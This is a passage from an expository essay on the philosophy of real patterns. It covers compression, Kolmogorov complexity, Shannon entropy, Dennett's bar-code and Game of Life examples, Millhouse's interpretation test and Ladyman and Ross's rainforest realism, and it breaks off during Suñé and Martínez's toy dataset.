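# Real patterns and computational mechanics: what makes a higher-level regularity real, and for whom

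## Patterns, compression and prediction

The problem of real patterns, in the philosophy of science, is whether higher-level regularities are in the world before anyone describes them, or are convenient summaries for creatures with our instruments, interests and limited memory. These regularities show up only when somebody summarises a system and leaves out most of its detail. For example, a gas heated in a sealed can presses harder on the walls, and people usually act on what they believe. Such systems hold far more detail than anyone can track, yet a few summaries predict very well what they will do next.

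In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett tied the reality of a pattern to compression and prediction. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross built on his idea in a 2007 book about what science finds in the world. Since 1989, the physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues have worked on computational mechanics, a mathematical method for constructing the smallest model that predicts a process as well as its past allows.

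### Macro-variables and coarse-graining

Gases are the usual first example because a few numbers summarize them almost perfectly. Classical mechanics describes a gas by its microstate, the position and velocity of every particle. *To be or not to be, but where?* (2024) compares this description, which takes on the order of 10^23 positions and velocities for each mole of gas, with one that uses only temperature, volume and pressure. For a fixed amount of gas, any two of these three numbers are enough, because the ideal gas law gives the third.

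Temperature and pressure are macro-variables, which summarise many microstates in one value. The rule that assigns a value to every microstate is called a coarse-graining. For temperature, the rule is an average proportional to the mean squared speed of the particles. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) gives the relative size of the fluctuations around that average as 1/√N for N particles. For 10^23 particles this is about three parts in a trillion, so the average is practically exact. The fluctuations rise to ten per cent in a gas of a hundred particles, and temperature then predicts the gas's behaviour poorly.

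A coarse-graining can also be seen as sorting microstates into blocks and treating all the states in a block as the same. Suppose a toy system has four microstates, each a pair of binary digits: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A variable equal to the first digit puts 00 and 01 in one block and 10 and 11 in the other, while a variable equal to the second digit groups 00 with 10 and 01 with 11. Which variable is better depends on the event to be predicted. If that event depends only on the first digit, the first variable keeps all the relevant information and the second keeps none. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) turns this into a rule that a macroscopic description is admissible when it keeps exactly the microscopic distinctions that determine a stated future observable.

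The words "a stated future observable" are essential there. Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate?* that without them the best predictor would be an empty one. If we put all microstates into a single block, we can predict that the system will be in that block tomorrow and never be wrong. So somebody has to choose what a good predictor should predict.

That choice gives some support to the convenience view. Some physicists go further and hold that entropy, the thermodynamic quantity that rises when ice melts, only measures an observer's ignorance of the molecules. Shalizi and Moore reply that this view has the absurd implication that an ice cube melts when someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. Macro-variables also have consequences that nobody's ignorance could produce. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives the example of a gas in an insulated cylinder, where slowly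 pushing the piston in raises the average kinetic energy of the molecules.

Shalizi and Moore argue that the right blocks are not purely discovered, because if they were simply a fact about the gas, physicists would have to use one level of description. In practice, physicists use several. Thermodynamics treats the gas as a whole, hydrodynamics follows local densities, and both theories pass their tests.

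so, a defender of discovery might reply: the argument assumes that only one set of blocks can be right, and two levels may each predict well as a plain fact about the same gas. Shalizi and Moore themselves settle on "both". What an observer can measure is a fact about the observer, and whether the resulting blocks predict their own future is a fact about the system.

### Kolmogorov complexity: a single string

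To compare summaries, one needs a measure of how much a description saves. Two theories supply one, and they apply to different things.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(S) of an individual string S is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs S and then halts. The philosophers Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, illustrate it with two strings of a million binary digits. The first records the tosses of a fair coin, and nobody can convey it much more briefly than by listing them. The second is "01" repeated half a million times, which a short one-line program can print.

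The definition depends only slightly on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the standard argument in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. For any two general-purpose languages there is a compiler from one to the other, so changing the language adds at most the compiler's length to K, and that length is the same for every string. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can outweigh everything else for very short ones, where a value of K means little without the language specified.

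Most strings have no pattern in this sense because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to find and print the first number whose complexity is at least m. This second program would need only a fixed number of bits plus roughly 2 log₂ m bits to state m, which for large m is far less than m. The number would then have a description shorter than m bits, which contradicts its complexity being at least m. In practice, people run a compressor such as gzip and use the size of the compressed file as an upper estimate of K. Because this is only an upper estimate, a poor result from gzip never shows that a string lacks a pattern.

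A string may also be easier to describe for someone who already has another string to hand. The conditional complexity K(S|T) is the length of the shortest program that outputs S when it can use T as an input. In Suñé and Martínez's example S is a recording of a conversation and T is a library of speech statistics, which often makes a shorter program possible. The saving is the mutual information between the two strings:

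I(S:T) = K(S) − K(S|T)

If T is a copy of S, the saving is nearly the whole of K(S). If T records the tosses of some unrelated coin, it is close to zero. (Grünwald and Vitányi use the shortest program for T in place of T itself, which makes the quantity symmetric up to a constant.)

### Shannon entropy: a random source

Claude Shannon's theory, from 1948, measures the process that produces strings. For a source that emits a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, each symbol independent of the last, the entropy in bits per symbol is

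H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

As Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, explains, this is the average surprise of a single draw, and also the smallest average number of bits per symbol from which a receiver can recover the sequence exactly. The formula gives these values:

| Chance of a 1 | Entropy per symbol (bits) | Bits for a million symbols |
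|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | about 81,000 |
| 10% | 0.469 | about 469,000 |
| 25% | 0.811 | about 811,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Shannon's theory and Kolmogorov's agree on average. Grünwald and Vitányi show that a long string from such a source has a Kolmogorov complexity of about n·H(p) bits, where n is its length. The two theories can differ on individual strings. Suppose a fair coin lands tails, recorded as 0, a thousand times in a row. Shannon's best code for that coin still uses a thousand bits, because every sequence of that length is equally likely, while a program that prints a thousand zeros needs far fewer.

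What counts as a pattern depends on whether we describe a single string or the process that generates it. A million fair coin tosses are incompressible as a string, but the process behind them is about as simple as a process can be. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a collection of Dennett's essays, contrasts Dennett's search for patterns in a single signal with Crutchfield's method, which models the whole ensemble of signals that a source might emit and so can model coin tossing just by tossing a coin.

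Shannon's theory has its own version of mutual information, which is the entropy of one variable minus the entropy that remains once another is known: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). It can detect order that the entropy of single symbols misses. Half the digits in the "01" string are 1s, so each digit taken alone has one bit of entropy, the same as a toss of the coin. But each digit determines the next, so the remaining entropy is zero and neighbouring digits share one bit of information, while neighbouring coin tosses share none.

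### Compressing a record and predicting what follows

So far the receiver has recovered every symbol, which is lossless compression, as in a zip file. Lossy compression gives up some accuracy for a shorter description, as mobile phones do with speech. In Krishnamachari's example, the sender transmits only the first of every two fair coin tosses, and the receiver writes it down twice. The message is half as long, and on average a quarter of the reconstructed tosses are wrong. Better codes on long sequences can approach 1 − H(0.25), or about 0.189 bits per toss, with the same error rate.

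A sender can shorten any record, even one of coin tosses, without finding a pattern in it, by tolerating enough mistakes. A short lossy description is therefore evidence of a pattern only relative to a standard for what it had to preserve. Rizi classes coarse-graining as lossy compression, and for a gas the standard is predictive. The velocity of a single molecule can't be recovered from the temperature, but the temperature and volume together give the pressure.

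Compressing recorded data is also a different task from predicting new data. Grünwald and Vitányi split the description of a string into two parts. The first specifies a set of strings to which it belongs, and the second gives its position in that set. For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, the first part can specify the number of tosses and the number of heads, which takes a few dozen bits. The second part then needs about 469,000 bits to identify the actual sequence. Only the first part helps someone betting on the next toss. The second part records noise, which a lossless description must include.

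One could instead choose a set that contains only the recorded string. The first part of the description then holds all the information, and the total is just as short to within a constant. But this description overfits, because it reproduces the record and offers no guidance beyond it. Since total length doesn't distinguish the two descriptions, Grünwald and Vitányi also require the simplest of the sets that give the shortest total.

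Suñé and Martínez object that even the two-part method does not quite match what scientists usually mean by a pattern, because it aims to capture all the regularity in a dataset at once. Geneticists, for example, study stretches of DNA in which one pair of letters is unusually common. Knowing where those stretches lie tells them something about the genome, but not nearly enough to reproduce it.

### Existence, detection and duration

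People who argue about whether a pattern is real often fail to distinguish whether it exists, who can detect it, and how long it lasts.

The random-number generator in an ordinary computer shows that a pattern can exist without being detected. Its output looks patternless, but Dennett notes that a short routine produces all of it, and anyone who has the routine can reproduce the whole series. For him, a pattern exists if there is a description shorter than the item-by-item record, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Detection depends on much else, including the observer's senses, background knowledge and computing power, and the layout of the data. Most people spot a figure's mirror symmetry at once when its axis is vertical but miss it when someone turns the page a few degrees.

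*Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) argues that macroscopic properties in thermodynamics are subjective only in the sense that a microscope is, because its eyepiece must suit human eyes but the specimen is no less objective for that. On this account, a thermodynamic pattern isn't the work of certain observers just because only they can find it. This is a fair answer to the worry about detection, but it doesn't explain why one set of macro-variables deserves to be measured before another, which is the harder part of the convenience view to address.

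A pattern can exist in a record and be obvious to everyone, yet still not last. Rizi gives the example of a fridge magnet. Below about 450°C, the spins of its electrons line up, and a single macro-variable, the magnetisation, stands in for about 10^23 of them. Heating the magnet past that point destroys the alignment, though the electrons and the laws of physics stay the same. A record taken at room temperature may contain no sign that this would happen.

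Physicists know the temperature at which the summary fails for the magnet. Rizi adds that in biological, cognitive and social systems, the macro-variables also store information about past configurations, so what the system does next depends on how it reached its current state. The conditions under which a pattern holds may shift as such a system runs, and a long, well-compressed record is weaker evidence about its future than it would be for a gas.

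## Dennett: patterns that compress and predict

Dennett developed his test in a dispute about whether beliefs exist. People routinely predict what others will do by assuming that they have beliefs and desires and act sensibly on them. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. Around 1990, most of them thought that either beliefs were real, like viruses, or neuroscience would show that they were imaginary, like banshees. Dennett wanted a position in between, and he explained it by comparing beliefs with centres of gravity.

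A centre of gravity is a mathematical point. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the empty space in the middle, yet engineers use such points to work out whether a loaded lorry will tip over. Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and critics attacked the comparison from opposite sides. Peter Smith thought such points were obviously useful fictions, while Fred Dretske thought they were obviously real. Dennett set aside the question of whether abstract objects exist in general. He defined his own "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. It exists in whatever sense a centre of gravity does, but it has no scientific use. Physicists keep centres of gravity because they help to represent real forces. To judge beliefs in the same way, Dennett needed a general account of when an abstraction captures something in the world.

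### Beating the bit map

Dennett's account starts from six printed pictures, which he calls frames. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. All six start from the same pattern, which he calls bar code, where each row alternates ten black dots with ten white to make five black bars. His program also flipped some of the dots at random, very few in frame D and so many in frame F that the bars disappear.

A bit map describes a frame dot by dot. It takes 900 bits and works for any picture, patterned or not. A sender could instead give the rule for the bars and then list the dots that break it. By Dennett's test, the frame contains a real pattern if this or any other description is shorter than the bit map.

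Dennett did not calculate the savings, but Shannon's entropy formula gives a good estimate. If a fraction p of the 900 dots are wrong, an ideal code for identifying them takes about 900 × H(p) bits. The more obvious method of listing each wrong dot's position takes about ten bits per dot, because ten binary digits are enough to number 900 positions.

| Share of dots wrong | Wrong dots, on average | Bits to list their positions | Bits with an ideal code | Saving on the bit map, before the rule |
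|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 | 0 |

The rule for the bars adds a small fixed number of bits to every row, so at 50% noise the description is slightly longer than the bit map. At 25% the frame still contains bar code, but someone who could only list positions would need 2,250 bits and would wrongly conclude that it had no pattern. A frame therefore passes the test if a shorter description exists, even if nobody has one.

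Ordinary image compression behaves much the same way. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces six increasingly noisy images by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse. Each image takes 65 KB uncompressed, while the compressed files take 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB, from least to most noisy.

Frame F came from the same program as the others, so it is tempting to say that the bars are in it but hidden. Dennett resists this. He holds that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition, and in F the exceptions have used up the whole saving. The history of a frame therefore doesn't settle which patterns it contains. (F may contain a different one. The noise was only pseudo-random, so if the noise generator, its starting value and the rule for the bars fit into fewer than 900 bits, they make a shorter description of F.)

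Dennett specifies in a footnote that a description must belong to a general system that could convey any frame. Otherwise, a sender and receiver who had agreed to call the frames A to F could identify each one with a single letter. There are 2^900 possible frames, so a system that named them all would need some names as long as the bit map.

People often don't want an exact copy. Someone who cares only about the amount of noise will treat frames A and C as the same pattern, because both are bar code with 25% noise, even though their individual dots differ. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield credit Dennett as the first, as far as they know, to make error-tolerant predictors central to an account of what patterns are.

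### Gliders and a chess player

The frames are still pictures. For patterns that change over time, Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. Its world is a grid of square cells, each on or off, with eight neighbours. If exactly three of a cell's neighbours are on, it will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Every other cell will be off. Anyone who knows the state of the whole grid can apply this rule repeatedly to calculate any later state without error.

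Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. The simplest one that travels is the glider, a group of five cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. The cells stay in place and only switch on and off, but an observer who thinks in gliders sees a single object crossing the grid.

The glider description takes far fewer bits and much less computation than the bit map. Take a single glider on an otherwise empty 1,000-by-1,000 grid (the example and its figures are not Dennett's). The bit map takes a million bits, while the glider's position, direction and current shape take about 24. To find its position after 400 steps, one shifts both coordinates by 100 instead of updating a million cells 400 times.

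In return, the observer accepts some risk of error. Debris from earlier events may hit the glider and break it up, so predictions about gliders, unlike predictions about cells, hold only if nothing gets in the way.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, explains that tracking high-level objects takes fewer bits than recording every cell at every step. This is true, but stating the starting grid and Conway's rule also takes fewer bits, and together they describe the whole later history exactly, gliders included. Talk of gliders can hardly shorten that description. Unlike the bar-code rule, it mainly saves calculation, and it lets the observer ignore the rest of the grid. So if gliders are to count for more than the rule that produces them, the amount of computation has to matter as well as the length of the description.

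The savings are far greater for larger structures. In principle, gliders and other small arrangements can serve as the parts of a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program and play against itself. Dennett cites William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10^13 cells. On a screen with cells a millimetre wide, the machine would be three kilometres across.

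From what Dennett calls the physical stance, an observer could follow this machine cell by cell. From the design stance, the observer sees parts that do their jobs, whether these are gliders or the symbols and memory states of a computer. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the machine as an agent with beliefs about the board and a wish to win, and predicts that it will make the move that best serves that wish. The observer can work out White's best move in their head this way, while making the same prediction from the physical stance means computing trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

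But the chess program may play badly, and then the best move is the wrong prediction. Debris may also drift in and break the computer before the game ends. An observer who computed every cell would foresee both, but nobody could do that much computation.

To read the grid as chess, the observer also needs a scheme that assigns moves to streams of gliders. Once the scheme is fixed, "rook takes queen" is a prediction about which stream will appear next, and the observer can check it against the cells.

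*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) notes that the Game of Life is simple at its lowest level, while beliefs and desires are notoriously complex at that level. Dennett nevertheless thinks that higher-level patterns save the same kind of predictive work in both cases. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when someone throws a brick at them, but nobody could do it by tracing light from the brick to the eye and signals from the eye to the muscles.

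### Jones and Brown place their bets

If a simple description with many errors can be worth having, two people may describe the same data differently and both do well. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones expects a plain bar code pattern and allows for frequent errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones dismisses as noise, and his more complicated rule fails only 5% of the time. Brown claims that his pattern is the real one and Jones's is only an appearance. Jones replies that his pattern can't be an illusion, because he makes money betting on it.

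If Jones is wrong 25% of the time, he gains an average of 50 pence for each pound he bets at even odds. Brown gains 90 pence. Jones gets just as rich if he places nearly twice as many bets, which his easier rule may allow him to do.

One can also compare Jones's and Brown's descriptions by total length, which Gładziejewski writes as L(M) + L(D|M), the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model. For 900 dots, encoding the exceptions takes about 730 bits for Jones and about 258 for Brown, so Brown's total is shorter if his rule is less than about 470 bits longer than Jones's. Statisticians who follow the minimum description length principle would choose the description with the shorter total. By Dennett's looser standard, both patterns are real as long as both descriptions are shorter than the bit map, and choosing between them depends on how serious errors are and how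 much calculation one can do.

Betting and compressing are closely related tests. Anyone who predicts the dots better than chance can also shorten the record by sending the rule and a code for the misses, provided the record is long enough for this to save more bits than the rule takes up. Compressing the record is a less secure sign that someone can predict, because a rule that fits past dots may not fit later ones.

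Dennett finds the same trade-off between accuracy and effort in nature and in science. An insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater just averages over the area where the ants are. Engineers use Newton's mechanics for most purposes even though Einstein's is more accurate.

### Two readings of Ella

Jones and Brown have little reason to argue about the dots, but more is at stake when they interpret a person called Ella. Each attributes beliefs, desires and intentions to her, and their attributions agree in outline but not in every detail. Over the years both men predict her behaviour well. When their predictions differ, each is sometimes right, and nothing in the record would help either of them improve his interpretation.

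One of their disagreements might be momentous. In Dennett's example, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett thinks that even if she does, it need not follow that Brown understood her and Jones didn't. Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster.

One could object that a closer look at Ella in her last moments would have favoured Brown. Dennett agrees, but says that looking that closely means leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Both men had agreed to ignore that level of detail to make prediction feasible, and a closer look would also have revealed similar warning signs before Brown's own failures. So two readings can be equally real patterns in one person's life and still differ on a crucial case, with no deeper fact that makes one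 of them the true account of what Ella believed.

Dennett still holds that some readings are better than others. Suppose someone insists that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil, and so did not believe the gun was loaded, but has to invent a fantasy to explain her mistake. A reading that can be defended only with such inventions is wrong.

Some arithmetic, again not Dennett's, supports him up to a point. Suppose each reading gets 80% of yes-or-no predictions right and their errors are independent. The readings then agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they are right about 94% of the time. Someone who knew both would therefore predict Ella better than either man, by betting heavily when the readings agreed. This makes the readings less like rivals than Jones and Brown suppose, but when they disagree, each is right half the time, so combining them doesn't help.

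### Realist or instrumentalist

Dennett places his view among four others, all of which accept that folk psychology predicts behaviour well, or at least seems to. Jerry Fodor held that it works because beliefs are structures in the brain, sentences in a language of thought. On his view, the untidy pattern in behaviour is a clean pattern in the brain with noise added, much as the frames were perfect bars with noise added.

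Dennett answers with another set of pictures. He scattered black dots thickly around five vertical lines and more thinly between them. A program then repeatedly chose three dots, one above another, and gave all three the colour of the majority. Edges much like those of bar code gradually appeared, though the process had not started with sharp-edged bars. A careful observer can still tell these pictures from the earlier ones, because the new ones more often have edges slightly out of place. But it can be rational to ignore the difference and call both bar code. In the same way, beliefs could be a real pattern in behaviour without a matching sentence in the brain. He suggests that selection can keep such a pattern in place, and that the sharp edges of beliefs may come partly from the words people use to report them.

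Dennett holds that beliefs can be causes even if they are only patterns in behaviour. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. What the sign means to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or lettering does, and he takes a predictive pattern of this sort to be a causal power.

Donald Davidson's view is closer to Dennett's. Both accept W. V. Quine's thesis that two translation manuals for a language can fit everything its speakers do, with no fact to decide between them. Davidson compared such manuals to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates how much the manuals can differ, because Jones and Brown bet differently on what Ella will do, while a choice of temperature scale never changes anyone's bet on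 tomorrow's weather.

Richard Rorty located the pattern that folk psychology describes only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett replies by comparing folk psychology with astrology, which also has devoted users and an elaborate system. Astrologers have made money selling their patterns, but no one has got rich betting on them. Paul Churchland accepted that folk psychology predicts successfully but still expected neuroscience to replace beliefs with something better. Dennett grants that a detailed enough description of the brain would predict more, but it might be so cumbersome that hardly anyone would give up folk psychology for it. He offers to discuss odds with anyone who wants to bet on a better general-purpose system.

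Dennett calls his position mild realism early in the paper, but by the end he declines to say whether it is a sort of realism or a sort of instrumentalism, the view that theories are only tools for prediction. It is partly realist because a description can be more efficient than the bit map regardless of anyone's opinion, and partly instrumentalist because the choice among several successful descriptions is a practical one.

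### Millhouse's stricter test

Some of Dennett's successors thought this left too little realism. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021), Millhouse objects to the idea that a high-level model is a compressed representation of a system's fine-grained behaviour. He argues that this idea does not fit how data scientists work, which weakens the usual justification for real patterns. Dennett's own examples do not all fit the idea either. Trillions of cells can't be reconstructed from a list of chess moves, so the chess description does not improve on the bit map in the way that the bar-code rule does.

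Millhouse (2022), in *Really Real Patterns*, proposes a different criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as an instance of the pattern. Suppose, for example, that someone films a cloud and pairs each frame with a position from a famous chess game. Under that pairing the cloud "plays" the game perfectly, and the rules of chess describe its play compactly. But the match comes entirely from the pairing, and one could construct a similar pairing for any object that changes often enough.

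Millhouse therefore measures the interpretation itself. If a system really has the pattern, a short program can translate its physical states into the states of the model. According to Geometry Matters, this is possible when the physical states that stand for the same thing resemble one another and differ from those that stand for something else. Gliders meet this condition easily, since each has one of a few shapes. The cloud fails it because its interpreter needs a separate entry for every frame.

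The Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse worked at the time, illustrates the danger with a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with social perspective-taking. The researchers meant to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data.

Millhouse recounts in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026) that Dennett had planned to respond to each chapter of a book on real patterns that Millhouse co-edited, but died before he could. Dennett's 1991 paper does provide the basis for a reply. The interpretation scheme has to count as part of the description, just as the names of the frames had to belong to a general system. The cloud's pairing is then at least as long as the game it is supposed to reveal, and it doesn't help predict the cloud's next shape. The scheme for the chess-playing computer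 may be long too, but the observer has to specify it only once and can use it for every later move. On this reading, Dennett's test already penalises strained interpretations.

The reply works less well for systems that behave alike. One chess program might choose its moves by searching ahead, and another might look up the same moves in a table. A model that predicts only the moves fits both equally well, so Dennett's test cannot distinguish the programs. Millhouse's test can, if the model also describes how the program chooses. Dennett could add more data, such as the time each move takes, but Millhouse anticipates this and objects that Dennett doesn't explain when a dataset is rich enough to show what a system contains.

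Dennett's best course is probably to accept the result. He had already said that it can be rational to give one description to pictures with different origins, and he could likewise describe both programs as chess players, whatever else they are. In *Everett and Structure*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace offers a broader version of Dennett's view. His "Dennett's criterion" ties the reality of a pattern to the explanatory power of theories that include it, as well as to their predictive reliability. A theory that explained why one program slows down in difficult positions could then be a reason to describe the two differently.

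One weakness of Millhouse's test is that the choice of programming language matters most for short programs, which are what he is looking for. A language with a built-in command for the cloud's pairing would make that interpretation trivial, so he still needs a reason to exclude such languages. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, doubts that any available criterion can separate real patterns from spurious ones, and concludes that if one pattern is real, all of them are.

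## Ladyman and Ross: patterns that science cannot do without

Dennett set out to defend beliefs and was sceptical about metaphysics in general. Ladyman and Ross turned his test into a criterion for everything that exists, from electrons to hurricanes and people. Ross named the view in *Rainforest Realism* (2000), and Ladyman, Ross and colleagues developed it at book length in *Every thing must go* (2007). Its slogan is "to be is to be a real pattern", which Ladyman repeats in Mindscape's *James Ladyman on Reality, Metaphysics, and Complexity*.

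Dennett counted both Jones's pattern and Brown's pattern as real because each describes the data more compactly than the bit map does. Ladyman and Ross are stricter and count a pattern as real only if scientists would miss something by leaving it out.

### The rainforest and the desert

The name is a reply to Quine, Dennett's teacher, who wanted the list of things that exist to be as sparse as a desert. For Quine, a thing exists if our best overall theory has to count it among the possible values of x in statements such as "there is an x that...". He imagined that theory written in formal logic, with physical objects and sets of them standing in for everything that biologists and economists study.

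In *Patterns All The Way Up*, a chapter in the book Millhouse and Ross co-edited, Ladyman objects that this leaves out almost everything in science, including most of physics, which deals mainly with things that aren't fundamental. Nobody could draw up the short list today, because physicists agree that their best fundamental theories are incomplete. Quine's criterion can't simply be extended to the other sciences either, because their objects don't fit into one domain. One model treats an iron bar as continuous matter and another treats it as a lattice of separate atoms, so a theory that combined the two would contradict itself.

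Ladyman proposes instead that something exists if it is indispensable to projectible generalisations that predict and explain how the world behaves. By this criterion, temperature exists because the gas laws can't be stated without it, whatever underlies it. Ladyman and Ross hold that nobody knows whether reality has a bottom level, so an account of what exists shouldn't assume that it does.

Some metaphysicians would count a higher-level thing as real only if more basic science can't account for it. Franklin and Robertson (2021), in *Emerging into the Rainforest*, reject this test because it would exclude viruses, which are plausibly reducible but too important to science to leave out. They also complain that philosophers who accept a wide range of higher-level things often say little about which ones qualify. A follower of Quine could make the same complaint, and argue that viruses and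 temperatures are indispensable only to people who can't keep track of every atom. Ladyman and Ross therefore need a sense of "indispensable" that doesn't depend on human limits, and they try to supply one in their 2007 definition.

### The 2007 definition

Suñé and Martínez quote the definition and take it apart. In slightly simpler words, a pattern P is real if and only if it meets these conditions:

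- P is projectible.
- P has a model that carries information about at least one pattern D, in an encoding with a lower logical depth than D's bit map.
- No physically possible device could project D by computing information about another real pattern with a lower logical depth than P.

Ladyman and Ross use "pattern" for any string of symbols, so D can be any body of data.

One thing projects another if somebody could calculate the second from the first. For example, somebody who knows the current positions and velocities of several bodies can use the equations of gravity to calculate where one of them will be next year. A pattern is projectible only if it allows such calculations for many inputs that nobody has observed yet. Ladyman and Ross add this requirement to exclude a machine with a single rule, "given this input, print that output", which would get one case right without capturing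 any regularity.

Suñé and Martínez doubt that the addition helps. They point out that one could join all the inputs into a single long input and all the outputs into a single long output, and a machine with one rule could then pair the two. That works if somebody lists the inputs and outputs afterwards, but a machine built before the inputs arrive could contain that list only by luck. The word "unobserved" therefore matters more than they acknowledge.

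The definition mentions a model because scientists often have access only to a model of what they study, as with the interior of the Sun. An artificial example shows what the ban on redundant patterns excludes. Suppose someone combines the temperature of a gas with the day of the week. The combination predicts the pressure exactly as well as the temperature does, but scientists would gain nothing by listing it as a further thing in the world. Ladyman and Ross want only the temperature to count as a real pattern.

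### Program length and computing time

Logical depth is a measure devised by the physicist Charles Bennett. It is the number of steps a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest program, or from one nearly as short, since a few extra bits sometimes make a program much faster. Three strings of a million binary digits show how it differs from Kolmogorov complexity:

| String | Shortest program | Computing time from that program |
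|---|---|---|
| A million fair coin tosses | About a million bits, because it has to list them | Short: it copies the list |
| "01" half a million times | Very short | Short: it prints the same two digits repeatedly |
| A 1,000-by-1,000 Game of Life grid, a billion steps after a simple start | Short: the rule, the start and the number of steps | Up to 10^15 cell updates, unless there is a shortcut |

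The coin tosses have far higher Kolmogorov complexity than the other two strings. The grid has the greatest logical depth, because a short program can generate it but needs many steps to do so.

Gliders show why the definition refers to computing time. A description in terms of gliders is hardly shorter than Conway's rule and the starting grid, but it saves a great deal of calculation, so it has a much lower logical depth than the bit map. A prediction is also useful only if the calculation finishes before the event, which depends on the number of steps, not the length of the program.

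Suñé and Martínez call logical depth an idiosyncratic choice, since most of the literature on patterns uses Kolmogorov complexity. They use Kolmogorov complexity too, and say that readers who prefer logical depth can put it back throughout. The choice makes no difference to their own examples, which are random strings that a computer only has to copy, but it would make a great deal of difference to gliders.

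### Scale and perspective

Ladyman and Ross hold that what exists depends on scale, a view they call the scale-relativity of ontology. Ladyman gives the example of the law of the lever, which applies to rigid bodies. No real bar is quite rigid, but under a light enough load a bar bends so little that the law works. Similarly, the best laboratory vacuum on Earth contains more atoms per unit of volume than some gases that astronomers study. Whether a region contains a gas depends on whether describing it as a gas is effective at the scale in question.

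The relevant scale can be length, time or energy, or the number of parts and how often they interact. Chemistry, for instance, has no subject matter at temperatures too high for electrons to stay bound to nuclei. Egg (2018), in *Dissolving the Measurement Problem Is Not an Option for the Realist*, mentions a case from quantum field theory, where the time and energy scales determine whether something counts as a lasting particle or a passing excitation of a field.

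This need not make existence a matter of convenience, because our purposes don't determine whether a simplification works. Ladyman makes this point about James Clerk Maxwell's remark that a body, even a planet, counts as a particle if, for the purposes of an investigation, one can neglect the distances between its parts. An astronomer who chooses to treat Mars as a point will predict its orbit well, but nobody can make classical mechanics work for electrons by choosing to.

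Ladyman and Ross once drew a stronger conclusion from scale-relativity, that a measuring device doesn't exist at all from a microscopic perspective, so physicists need not assign it a quantum state. This was their reply to a problem in quantum mechanics. A particle can be in a superposition of two states, and if the theory also applies to the instrument that measures the particle, the instrument should end up in a superposition of two readings, although people only ever see one. Egg objects that the two scales are not independent, since a measuring device is useful because something microscopic changes its reading. He is right, but scale-relativity still holds, because each scale can have its own inventory of things even if events at one scale affect events at another. Ladyman stresses that the links between scales are systematic. For example, ray optics works when the wavelength of light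 is small compared with the objects it meets, and wave optics explains the diffraction that appears when it isn't.

The definition refers to physically possible devices rather than the people or instruments that happen to exist. If it referred to actual observers, the interior of the Sun would have contained no real patterns until somebody could model it. If it allowed every imaginable device, patterns that every computer in our universe needs might count as redundant because a computer with infinite memory could do without them. Physical possibility lies between these extremes and depends on the laws of nature, not on anyone's interests.

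Ladyman gives a further reason to speak of perspectives. He argues that no usable theory could describe the whole universe at every scale, because the agents who use a theory can't include a complete description of themselves in it. They also need channels that bring them information about the system they describe, and internal states to compute with. A perspective in this sense is a position from which something could gather and process information, whether or not anything occupies it.

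### A redundant pattern that passes

To test the ban on redundancy, Suñé and Martínez restate the definition in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. On their version, P counts as real if at least one dataset D meets both of these conditions:

(i) I(D:P) > 0

(ii) No string Q has both K(D|Q) = 0 and K(Q) < K(P).

Condition (i) means that having P as an input shortens the program for D. Condition (ii) means that nothing simpler than P is enough to produce all of D. A simpler rival therefore makes P redundant only if it can produce all of D, even though P itself only has to shorten the program.

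P and its rivals need different standards. If a real pattern had to deliver the whole dataset, the stretches of DNA that geneticists study would not count. If a rival only had to help a little, any simple, barely informative string could displace a much better one. But using both standards together leaves a gap, which Suñé and Martínez show with a toy dataset.

They take three random strings, A1, A2 and A3, of 200 megabytes each, and join them to make A. The dataset D is A written twice, 1,200 megabytes in all. Since A is random, no program much shorter than 600 megabytes can produce D without input. With A as input, a program of about 54 bytes can produce D by printing A twice.

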